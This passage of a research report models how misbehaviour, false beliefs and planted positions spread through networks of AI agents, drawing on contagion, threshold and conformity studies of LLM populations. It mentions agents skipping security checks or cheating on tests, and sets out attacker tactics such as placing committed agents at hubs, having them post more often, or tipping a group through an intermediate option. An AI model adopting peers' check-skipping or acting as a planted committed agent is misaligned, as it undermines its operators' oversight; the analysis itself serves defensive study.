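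The threshold 1/κ assumes random wiring, and when the wiring isn't random, it can be too high or too low. Russo describes a network in which a tenth of the changes form a randomly wired core with three connections each, while the rest form isolated pairs. The overall κ is 0.5, which seems to rule out a large outbreak, but a fault could spread through the core once q exceeded 50%. Conversely, in large simulated networks based on the repository data, spread became self-sustaining only at values of q 14–21% above 1/κ, possibly because changes to the same file are all connected to each other, so a fault often reaches a change that already has it. Russo warns against correcting the real thresholds by this amount, because the simulated networks were much denser than the real ones.

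Many of the connections may also carry few faults. In the repository with the highest κ, 96% of the connections ran through documentation and files that configure automated testing. When Russo counted only shared program code, the repository's κ fell from 283 to 25. Ten of the thirteen repositories still had thresholds below 5% on this measure, and those ten contained 41.2% of all the changes.

### Possible links and actual exposure

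A shared message board seems to be the most dangerous layout. If 1,200 agents all expose one another, each has 1,199 connections, κ is 1,198, and the threshold is about 0.08%. The eigenvalue formula gives almost the same figure. At q = 3%, R would be about 36, and with ten times as many agents it would be about 360.

This assumes that every agent reads every post. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and an agent with a limited context and its own task is unlikely to read that many. Newman likewise distinguishes a connection between people, which makes contact possible, from the actual contact needed to transmit a disease.

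Suppose instead that each of N agents writes one post and reads r posts chosen at random. Together they read Nr posts, so each post has r readers on average, and

R ≈ rq

Once a board has at least 20 agents, R does not depend on how many more it has. If each agent reads 20 posts and q is 3%, R is 0.6 whether the board has 1,200 agents or 12,000. On a board with fewer than 20 agents, each new agent adds to what the others read. On a larger board, a new agent's posts only replace others that agents would have read. For simple contagion, more connection therefore raises R only where it increases exposure.

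Limited reading also removes the effect of uneven connections. An agent with k connections that reads from only r of them, chosen at random, catches the infection from a given infected neighbour with probability qr/k. A hub can pass the infection to more agents but is less likely to catch it from any one neighbour, and the two effects cancel. The average number of new infections per infected agent becomes R = qr(⟨k⟩ − 1)/⟨k⟩, which is close to qr when agents have many connections, however unevenly they are distributed. Newman derived a similar result for senders. If an infected individual's chance of transmitting along each connection is inversely proportional to its number of connections, no epidemic is possible on any randomly wired network.

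The cancellation fails if infected posts attract more readers than others. In the example with R = 0.6, a board that made infected posts twice as likely to be read would raise R to 1.2. If all 1,200 agents instead read the same 20 featured posts, R stays at 0.6 as long as the board features infected posts no more often than others. But most infected posts then have no readers, and the one in sixty that is featured reaches everyone and infects about 36 agents.

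A single agent that reads everything can also make the spread depend on population size again. Suppose one agent summarises the whole board and the other agents all read its summary in addition to their 20 posts. An infected post has a 3% chance of infecting the summariser, which then infects about 36 others. The summary therefore adds about 1.1 infections per infected agent to the original 0.6, which is enough to pass the threshold if the summariser can be reinfected after each reset. With twice as many agents on the board, the summary would add about 2.2.

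## What if an agent follows only after several neighbours have?

The calculations so far apply to simple contagion. In complex contagion, an agent adopts a behaviour only after several of its neighbours have. An agent might ignore one neighbour that skips a security check but treat the check as optional once half its neighbours skip it. Under some rules of this kind, extra connections make an outbreak less likely.

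### A crowd of 100 people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

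If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Changing one person's threshold has reduced the number of rioters from 100 to one. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. An operator who finds 100 agents misbehaving could easily make this mistake and decide that all of them were badly trained.

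The outcome can be read off the distribution of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at most x. If a share r(t) is rioting now, then everyone with a threshold of r(t) or less will be rioting at the next step:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing at a *fixed point*, where F(r) = r, meaning that the people willing to riot are exactly those already rioting. In the first crowd, whenever n people are rioting, n + 1 people have thresholds of n or less, so the riot keeps growing until everyone has joined. In the second crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the riot reaches a fixed point at one rioter.

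Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, the riot ends with roughly six people or fewer. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone riots. The average threshold hasn't changed, but the wider spread gives enough people low thresholds to bring in the next group. The average threshold of a population of agents is therefore not enough to predict what the population will do.

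Chance also affects how far a riot spreads. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99, about 37% of them will contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half the crowds will therefore produce no rioters or just one, even though they all come from the same population.

### The same rule on a network

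In the basic version of Granovetter's model, everyone responds to the whole crowd. In Watts's (2002) *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, each agent sees only its neighbours and compares the share that have adopted with its own adoption threshold φ.

A single neighbour is a share 1/k of an agent's k neighbours, so it can tip the agent only if the agent's threshold φ is at most 1/k. Watts calls such agents vulnerable. When only a few agents in a large random network have adopted the behaviour, hardly any agent has two adopting neighbours, so at first the behaviour can spread only through vulnerable agents. A global cascade reaches a fraction of the network that does not shrink to zero as the network grows. One seed can start such a cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that also makes up such a fraction.

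The test for such a cluster resembles the percolation formula, except that only vulnerable agents pass the behaviour on:

R = Σ (kp_k/⟨k⟩)(k − 1), summed over degrees k ≤ 1/φ

Suppose φ is 0.18 for every agent. An agent with five neighbours is vulnerable, because one neighbour is 20% of them. An agent with six is not, because one neighbour is only 16.7%. In a random graph, where any two agents are equally likely to be connected, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution and the sum simplifies to

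R = ⟨k⟩ × P(Poisson(⟨k⟩) ≤ 3)

The limit is three rather than five because the factor k(k − 1) shifts the Poisson distribution by two. Setting R = 1 gives ⟨k⟩ ≈ 1.02 and ⟨k⟩ ≈ 5.76. A single seed can start a global cascade only when ⟨k⟩ is between these values.

| Mean degree | Agents with at most five connections | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 |
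| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.34 |

The lower edge of this window is the ordinary percolation threshold. Below it, nearly every agent is vulnerable, but the network is split into pieces too small for the behaviour to spread far. Above the upper edge, the network is well connected, but most agents have too many neighbours for a single one to tip them. At a mean degree of 6, 45% of agents would still follow a single neighbour, but the behaviour doesn't spread widely because these agents have few connections and too many of those lead to agents that resist.

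An operator would also see different patterns at the two edges. Near the lower edge, cascades come in all sizes. Just inside the upper edge, almost every seed fails, but the rare one that succeeds spreads to nearly the whole network. This happens because once the vulnerable cluster has adopted, the other agents have several adopting neighbours instead of one, and they adopt too. In one set of 1,000 simulated runs on networks of 1,000 agents with a mean degree of 6.14, Watts saw a single global cascade, which reached every agent. In networks this small, cascades remain possible slightly above the theoretical edge.

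Hubs tend to block cascades here, whereas in simple contagion uneven connections lower the outbreak threshold. A hub with 100 neighbours adopts only after 18 of them have. Watts found that networks with a few very large hubs were much less vulnerable to random seeds than random graphs with the same mean degree. Hubs are still dangerous as seeds, because near the edges of the window, the chance that a seed sets off a global cascade is roughly proportional to its number of connections.

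### A share of neighbours or a fixed number?

The upper edge exists only because Watts's agents respond to the share of their neighbours that have adopted a behaviour. Suppose a random 5% of a population has already adopted it. The next table gives the chance, under each of two rules, that an agent has enough adopting neighbours to follow.

| Connections | Agent needs 18% of its neighbours | Agent needs two neighbours |
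|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% (one is enough) | 2% |
| 20 | 1.6% (needs four) | 26% |
| 50 | 0.08% (needs nine) | 72% |

Each new connection most likely leads to an agent that has not adopted. Under the share rule, this dilutes the influence of the neighbours that have. Agents that have not adopted don't count under the number rule, so each new connection is another chance to reach one that has.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, explain when each rule is plausible. A threshold set as a share of neighbours makes sense if those who have not adopted push in the opposite direction. For example, someone deciding whether to drop litter may weigh the neighbours who litter against those who don't. If people who have not adopted have no influence, a threshold set as a number of neighbours makes sense. An urban legend, for instance, may become credible after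 three people have told it, however many others have never mentioned it.

Both situations can arise among AI agents. An agent that sees a vote tally, such as 12 of 50 in favour, learns how many agents disagree. An agent that reads a message board sees posts from agents that used a shortcut, but agents that worked normally may have posted nothing about it. An agent is therefore more likely to respond to the share of agents when it sees a tally, and to the number when it reads a board. Adding agents could protect a group that sees tallies but endanger one that relies on a board.

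Even under the share rule, extra connections protect only against small shocks. Economists know this effect from banking. Suppose a bank has lent 20 million dollars in equal amounts to other banks, has 4 million in capital to absorb losses, and recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. With four borrowers, one default costs it 5 million and ruins it. With ten borrowers, one default costs 2 million and the bank survives, but three defaults cost 6 million and ruin it. Gai and Kapadia's *Contagion in financial networks* (2010) used methods close to Watts's and found that well-connected banking systems can make contagion rare but very widespread when it does occur. In the model in Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi's *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), dense connections stabilise the system when shocks are small but spread the damage when shocks are large.

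Among agents, a large shock could come from a single shared cause. If all the agents see one another and φ is 18%, a faulty shared file that makes 20% of them misbehave at once will lead the rest to misbehave too. Having so many connections lets each agent ignore a single misbehaving agent, but it also exposes each one to all the faulty agents.

### Clusters and long ties

Which agents are connected also matters. In a clustered network, an agent's neighbours tend to be connected to each other, as in a project team whose members all read each other's notes. A long tie connects agents that are otherwise far apart in the network, such as members of two different teams.

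In simple contagion, long ties speed up the spread because a single one can carry an infection into a new part of the network. Centola and Macy showed that long ties may not speed up the spread when an agent needs two adopting neighbours before it adopts. In their simplest example, the nodes form a ring and each is connected to the two nearest nodes on each side. Two adjacent adopters are both neighbours of the next node along, so it adopts too, and adoption travels around the ring. A single long tie to the far side gives a node there only one adopting neighbour, so it does not adopt. Starting a new cascade there takes three long ties. Two lead to the same node, which adopts, and the third leads to one of that node's neighbours, which then has two adopting neighbours and adopts as well.

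Three randomly placed ties are very unlikely to line up this way. If they replace local ties, they may also break the chain along which adoption was already spreading. Centola and Macy tested this on a grid of 40,000 nodes with eight neighbours each, replacing more and more local ties with random ones. Simple contagion spread faster as the number of random ties grew. When nodes needed more than one adopting neighbour, a few random ties made no difference. A moderate number sped up the spread if the threshold was low, but beyond a critical point, cascades abruptly went from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

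If agents adopt a habit such as skipping checks only after several neighbours have, it could take over one team and never reach the next, even if a few agents belong to both. A self-copying instruction that needs only one agent to read it would spread easily between the same teams.

The result depends on agents never adopting below their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that when thresholds are noisy, so that agents sometimes adopt below them, long ties speed up the spread. A little noise can be enough if agents are exposed repeatedly. Suppose an agent has one infected neighbour and a 2% chance of adopting each time it reads that neighbour's output. If the readings are independent, it has a 26% chance of adopting within 15 readings. On a random graph with a mean degree of 6, that gives R ≈ 1.6, so the behaviour can spread without any agent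 needing a second infected neighbour.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some noise of this kind seems likely. But the readings may not be independent, because an agent that remembers refusing a suggestion may go on refusing it. A 2% chance would then stay close to 2% over repeated readings.

A contagion can also be partly simple and partly complex. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a general model in which agents add up their exposure over recent contacts, and some need more exposure than others before they follow. The model produces disease-like spread if one contact is enough and becomes a threshold model if agents need many.

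### Which rule do AI agents follow?

Researchers can measure this by telling a model how many of its peers have adopted something and asking whether it will adopt it too. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) did so with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They gave the model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and calculated the probability that it would answer "ADOPT" rather than "DECLINE".

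The probability that an agent accepted the claim followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low when few peers had accepted the claim and rose steeply around a threshold, as complex contagion predicts. The threshold depended heavily on how the prompt described the peers and on the agent's own instructions. For a plausible forecast, it was three peers if the prompt described them as professional meteorologists, but more than nine if it described them as people known for spreading rumours. Agents told to be credulous accepted the claim after a single peer had, while those told to be sceptical never accepted it.

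Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on networks in which each had about six connections, and made 12% of them believe a forecast of 36°C from the start. They ran 100 simulations on clustered rings and 100 on nearly random networks:

| Model and claim | Final share of believers, clustered | Final share of believers, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, temperature | 83% | 65% |
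| Qwen2.5-3B, commute time | 62% | 48% |

Beliefs spread further on the clustered networks each time, as Centola and Macy's argument predicts. The experiment is weaker evidence of how agents behave by default, however, because the standard instructions told each agent that it tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, which is close to a description of complex contagion. The simulation also converted each agent's neighbours into a count out of ten, so an agent with three believers among six neighbours read that five of its ten peers believed. This made agents respond to the share of their neighbours who believed, rather than the number. The team also chose claims near the tipping point, where the network can make the most difference.

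Clustering may slow the spread in other conditions. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite work by Wan, Riedl and Lazer, who found that clustering helps only when adoption is very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it. The credulous agents don't meet the first condition because one peer is enough to convince them. In a population of such agents, clustering would repeat the claim to agents that already believe it, and random connections would probably spread it faster.

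The same experiments suggest that a belief can be hard to remove once it has spread. Banerjee and Moghaddas allowed believers to change their minds and added agents that never did. They raised the share of these committed agents from zero to 40% and then lowered it again. Most of the populations tipped as the share rose, but none tipped back, even when no committed agents were left. The gap between the two paths was widest for the least plausible claim. Resetting many agents at once should therefore work better than resetting them one by one among neighbours that still believe the claim.

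Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, also found S-shaped responses, with large differences between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could change its answer when only a minority disagreed. Their example prompt gives the peers' answers as percentages, so it doesn't show whether the models would respond to the share of peers who disagree or to the number.

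To separate the two rules, an experiment has to vary both how many contacts an agent has and how many of them have adopted the behaviour. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They told it to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it one of four political posts, and said how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. They varied the number of contacts from 1 to 155 and repeated each combination 200 times.

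The model followed neither rule. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, it shared the post at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same share, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The point at which the model became more likely than not to share moved as follows:

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Approximate number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
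| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Agents with more contacts followed once a smaller share (middle column) but a larger number (last column) of those contacts had, so the threshold was neither a fixed share nor a fixed number. Extra contacts diluted each exposure, but less than Watts's model assumes.

Among agents with few contacts, sharing depended heavily on the post. When one of three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the model shared it 82% of the time. It shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. The same model with the same instructions came close to simple contagion for one post but needed reinforcement for the others.

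This difference can reverse the effect of adding connections. Baumann and Starnini used the measured responses to calculate what fraction of 1,000 agents must share a post at the start for it to reach half the population. Their calculations closely matched simulations in which the language model made every decision.

| Post | Random graph, mean degree 2 | Random graph, mean degree 5 | Network with hubs, mean degree about 6 |
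|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Migration must be stopped | Over 30% | 21% | 13% |
| The police should be defunded | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Going from two connections to five made the population easier to tip for the first three posts, because agents could see several sharers at once, but harder to tip for the gun post. One sharer among two or three contacts had often been enough to spread the gun post, and the extra contacts diluted that sharer's influence. Even in the sparse network, R was about 0.79 for this post, so spread from a single seed would normally die out, but sixteen seeds among 1,000 agents were enough to reach most of the network.

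More connections also sped up agreement in experiments where agents never saw a tally. Passaro and colleagues simulated agents that met in pairs and chose words based on their five most recent meetings. Three of the four models they tested reached agreement sooner on denser networks. With four connections per agent, one model took up to twelve times as long to reach agreement as it did when any two agents could meet, but with 16 connections it took less than twice as long.

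None of these experiments measured the spread of misalignment. Sharing a political post or accepting a weather forecast has no downside for an agent, and a model might need to see more neighbours act before it deletes files or cheats on a test. Baumann and Starnini's agents also had no memory and saw only how many contacts had shared the post, not any arguments for it. One persuasive message might sway an agent that would otherwise need to see several contacts share the post, so researchers have to measure the rule for each behaviour and each channel.

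## How many committed agents can overturn a population?

A committed agent keeps its position whatever the others do, while an ordinary agent that breaks with the majority is likely to rejoin it. An attacker could create committed agents by instructing some sessions to always defend one position. In experiments with AI agents, the critical mass, or the share of committed agents needed to overturn a population, has ranged from almost none to more than half. Much of this variation comes from which position the agents hold at the start, which one the committed agents promote, and how much of what the other agents read comes from the committed ones.

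### A quarter of a human group

The best-known estimate comes from an experiment on people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added committed members who always gave the same alternative.

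In five groups, committed members made up less than 25% of the total, and the new name failed to take over. On average, only 6% of the other members were using it at the end. In the other five groups, the committed share was 25–31%, and most of the other members switched. In one pair of groups, adding a single committed member was enough for the new name to take over.

A simplified version of their model shows why the change is so sudden. Each person remembers their last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them gave, choosing at random if there is a tie. With 21% committed, about 1.5% of the others initially meet the new name often enough to switch. These converts expose other people to it, which raises the figure to about 2%, where it stops. With 25% committed, 3.4% switch at first, their influence raises this to more than 5%, and the growth continues until nearly everyone has switched.

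In the full model, the tipping point for a large population with this memory length is 24.3%. It is lower when people have shorter memories, because a few chance meetings with committed members can fill most of a short memory. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value.

### When every agent sees the tally

De Marzo and colleagues worked out a critical mass for AI agents that see everyone else's opinion. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political. In each simulation, a program repeatedly picked one of 50 copies of a model, showed it the others' current choices, and asked it to choose between the two opinions. The copy had no memory and did not see its own previous answer.

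Let m be the balance of opinion, the number of A supporters minus the number of B supporters, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The bias h is positive if the model leans towards A and negative if it leans towards B. The conformity β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At the steepest part of the curve, each additional percentage point of support for A raises the agent's chance of choosing A by β points.

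With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time if the others are evenly split. If only 3.5% of them support A, it chooses A 3.5% of the time, because conformity outweighs the bias toward A.

### The boundary for getting stuck

A large group stops changing when the share of agents that would choose A equals the share that already support it. In terms of m, this means

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

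This is the same fixed-point condition as in Granovetter's riot model, with a smooth curve in place of a list of individual thresholds. The solutions are the points where the left side, a straight line with slope 1, crosses the right side, an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, they cross only once, on the side the agents favour, and the group always ends up there.

If β is above 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable states, one on each side. The middle crossing is the dividing line between them. With a stronger bias, the middle crossing moves closer to the stable state on the disfavoured side, until the two meet and disappear. At that point the curve just touches the line, so its slope there is also 1. The slope of the curve at a crossing is β(1 − m²), which gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β). Substituting this into the fixed-point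 equation and solving for h gives the boundary:

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can get stuck against its own bias only if β is above 1 and |h| is below this value. For β = 2, the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441 ≈ 0.27.

A bias of 0.1 is well inside it. The three crossings are then at m ≈ 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93, which correspond to 99%, 40% and 3.5% support for A. If A starts with more than 40% support, nearly all the agents end up supporting A. If it starts with less, nearly all end up supporting B, although each agent leans towards A.

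De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. They ran each model on 20 random pairs of opinions, ten times per pair. Groups inside the boundary tended to stay on the disfavoured side, and groups outside it returned to the side they favoured.

### Tipping the group and tipping it back

Now add z committed agents for each ordinary one, all on the same side. Let s be 1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. Ordinary agents respond to the balance of the whole population, M, which includes the committed agents:

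M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M)

As z grows, the stable state on the side the committed agents oppose moves towards the dividing line. The population tips when the two meet, which happens at

z = β(1 − tanh²[β(M + h)]) − 1

Solving the two equations together for β = 2 and h = 0.1 gives two different critical masses:

| Change | Committed agents per 100 ordinary ones | Share of the whole population |
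|---|---|---|
| From A, the favoured side, to B | 28 | 22% |
| From B back to A | 11 | 10% |

These tipping points are proportions, so an attacker needs ten times as many committed agents to tip a population ten times the size. By contrast, in simple contagion above the outbreak threshold, one seed agent can be enough in a population of any size.

However, agents respond to the share of opinions they see, and committed agents can increase their share by posting more often than the others. If each committed agent appears three times in the list, ten committed agents per 100 ordinary agents are enough to tip the group from A to B, instead of 28.

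### Why the change outlasts the committed agents

After the committed agents leave, the ordinary agents still see one another's answers. In the example, about 96% of them support B, so each one the program picks has only about a 3.5% chance of choosing A. Resetting agents one by one would again do little, because each would face the same tally. An operator would have to change enough answers at once to bring support for A above 40%, or add agents committed to A, about 11 per 100.

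A finite group can eventually cross back over the dividing line by chance, but the wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. By the same equations, 50 agents would take tens of thousands of rounds on average, where a round is one new answer per agent, and 100 agents would take around 100 million rounds.

De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated this with Gemma 3 27B. They added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones discussing the gender question described earlier. The group changed sides and did not change back when the researchers removed the committed agents. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect, because the model's bias lay outside the boundary. Neither number is the minimum needed to tip a group. For some pairs of opinions, adding fewer than 10% committed agents was enough.

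More than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, which the paper calls ChatGPT. These percentages describe one list of opinions, which also includes pairs such as tea and coffee. They can also change with the prompt's wording. When the team rewrote the introduction to the list, the curve stayed S-shaped, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

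Larger groups may be more vulnerable. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose with group size, while bias tended to weaken. Stronger conformity and weaker bias both make it easier for a group to get stuck.

### When agents meet in pairs

Agents often hear from one colleague at a time, without seeing how many agents hold each view. Researchers study this case with the naming game, a version of the task that Centola's volunteers played. Two randomly paired agents each choose a word and gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings.

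In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that groups of 24 agents often preferred one word even when the individual agents started with no preference. Overturning the word a group preferred took more committed agents than overturning the alternative. According to Passaro and colleagues, the critical mass in these experiments ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

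Small groups can also be a poor guide to how large ones will behave. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models responded to every possible memory of up to five meetings. They then used these measurements to simulate large groups without calling the models each time. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", 60% of three-agent groups settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and essentially all groups of 1,000.

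Early chance can determine which word wins in a small group, but its effect averages out in a large one, where the group's preference decides. The size at which the outcome became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. An evaluator who watched ten copies of GPT-4o settle on "White" could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion about what a thousand copies would choose.

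The preference can reverse as the group grows. Individual copies of Llama 3.1 70B preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". *Indirect tipping* reports that critical mass can also rise or fall as a population grows, before levelling off.

### Hubs and sparse networks

Passaro and colleagues put simulated agents of this kind on networks and measured critical mass in groups of 10,000. In their most uneven network, agents had between four and 100 connections, with an average of 8.6. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections.

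Despite their different sizes, the three committed groups have similar shares of the network's connections. The most connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 connections each, which adds up to 16% of all connection ends. A random 16% of agents also have about 16%, and the least connected 35%, with four or five connections each, have about 17%. If agents meet along randomly chosen connections, the committed agents therefore take part in roughly the same share of conversations in each case. The match may be partly luck, because the medians combine results from four models and many word pairs. But it suggests that critical mass depends more on how often other agents hear from committed agents than on how many committed agents there are.

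Hubs also make simple contagion easier, though partly for a different reason. In simple contagion, a hub must be infected before it can infect others, whereas here an attacker places committed agents in the hubs from the start.

Most networked populations were easier to overturn than well-mixed ones. The next table gives the median critical mass for randomly placed committed agents. The preferred word is the word a well-mixed population chooses when it starts with no convention.

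| Model | Word to overturn | Four connections per agent | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 13% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 31% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.2% |

One possible reason is that some agents in a sparse network meet committed agents far more often than average. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone has four fixed neighbours, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbours and keep meeting them. These agents may switch first and then influence their own neighbours. In a well-mixed population, about 10% of every agent's meetings are with committed agents in the long run, so no group gets much more exposure than the rest.

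Randomly placed committed agents therefore usually found it harder to overturn an established convention in more connected networks, even though more connection generally helped populations agree in the first place. Llama was the main exception. Its preferred words were harder to overturn on a sparse network, and the network made no significant difference for its other words. QwQ's preferred words showed no consistent trend. Passaro and colleagues say researchers need to test more models before generalising.

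### Getting there through a third option

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention can depend on which alternative they promote. *Indirect tipping* measured this critical mass for every pair of options in several sets, including colours, shapes and words for emotions. In a simulated population based on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents being committed was enough to move the group from one emotion word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the group abandoned one word on its own, and no number of committed agents could bring it back.

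Because of these differences, an indirect route can require fewer committed agents than a direct one. For example, moving a group directly from A to B might take 40% committed agents, while moving it from A to C takes 15% and from C to B takes 20%. An attacker who can reassign the same agents after the first step needs only 20%. Even with a separate team for each step, the total is 35%.

Under 10% of the two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. A few options appeared repeatedly as the middle step, which would help a defender who knew which ones they were. But a test that only tries to push a group directly from A to B would miss its vulnerability to two-step routes.

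Making a third option available, even if nobody promoted it, lowered the critical mass for some changes and raised it for others. Committed agents could often leave before the change was complete, and the population would finish it without them. Leaving too early was risky, however, and in 3–13% of cases the population settled on the third option instead.

### One stubborn agent in a small team

In the naming game, a committed agent can only repeat its word. Agents in a working team can also argue. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. Each agent has a belief b, such as the probability it gives to each answer, and updates it in every round:

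bᵢ(t + 1) = γsᵢ + (1 − γ)[αbᵢ(t) + (1 − α) Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here sᵢ is the agent's initial belief, γ is its attachment to that belief, α is its tendency to keep its current belief, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. The weights add up to 1.

If ordinary agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts everyone it can reach, directly or through others, however large the population. It keeps pulling the others towards its position, and nothing pulls them back.

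If ordinary agents keep some attachment to their initial beliefs, the group ends up with a compromise. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show the weight of one stubborn agent's belief in the group's final average. The ordinary agents' final beliefs depend 20% on their initial beliefs and 80% on their peers, with equal attention to each peer.

| Position of the stubborn agent | Team of 6 | Team of 60 |
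|---|---|---|
| Hub that every other agent listens to | 83% | 80% |
| Any position, with everyone connected | 54% | 8% |
| Outer position around an ordinary hub | 40% | 5% |

Adding ordinary agents dilutes a stubborn agent's influence unless that agent is the network's hub. In a team that gets all its information from one supervisor, adding workers gives almost no protection against a compromised supervisor.

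Abedini and colleagues tested the model on teams of four to eight agents that answered common-sense questions or chose software tools. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer. They used only questions that the team answered correctly without the attacker, and measured how often agents that started with the right answer changed to a wrong one after ten rounds of discussion. In teams of six, the rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% with all agents connected to each other and 24% with the attacker in an outer position. The ranking matched the theory, and the fitted equations tracked the agents' reported beliefs closely for most models.

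One attacker in a team of six is 17% of the team, which is below the critical mass in many of the naming games, yet it still changed many answers. The results are not directly comparable, because these attacks often converted only some of the team. But a persuasive argument may also influence the team more than one vote in six would. If so, counting committed agents would understate their influence.

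### From words to harmful actions

None of these experiments involved a harmful action, which is the most serious objection to using their results for safety. The same objection applies to the experiments on political posts and weather forecasts. Naming games also reward agents for matching their partners. De Marzo's agents had no such reward, but they had to choose between two opinions. The program discarded any other answer and kept counting the agent's previous opinion. A working agent can refuse, ask a person or do something else.

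In the conformity model, a strong aversion to harm makes it harder for a group to get stuck on a harmful action. At β = 2, a group can get stuck only if its agents would choose the safe action less than about 74% of the time when their peers are evenly split. If they would choose it 95% of the time, the group can get stuck only if β exceeds about 3.2. De Marzo and colleagues didn't measure β or h for harmful actions, so it is unclear which deployed models would be safe by this standard.

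The agents' memories were also very limited. De Marzo's agents remembered nothing, and those in the naming games remembered three to five meetings. In Centola's model, a longer memory raises the critical mass, which suggests that agents with long histories would be harder to tip. But an agent that has written down reasons for its new position may also be harder to bring back to its old one. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that language models can behave inconsistently in social simulations, and uses simpler programmed agents instead.

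Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a group choice that departs from what individual agents prefer, which they distinguish from misalignment with human values. The same distinction applies to De Marzo and colleagues' measure, described earlier. If the group in the example chose the harmful side from an even start, 28 committed agents per 100 could move it to the safe side, and the result would still count as collective misalignment.

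## Do self-copying attacks pass the outbreak threshold?

Some attacks make an agent pass the attack on to other agents. In several experiments, these attacks spread from a few seeds to most of a population, so R was above 1 while few agents were infected. But the experimental designs largely determined how many agents an infected session could reach and how long it stayed infected. The results are therefore better evidence about the transmission probability q than about R in ordinary use.

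### The first AI worms

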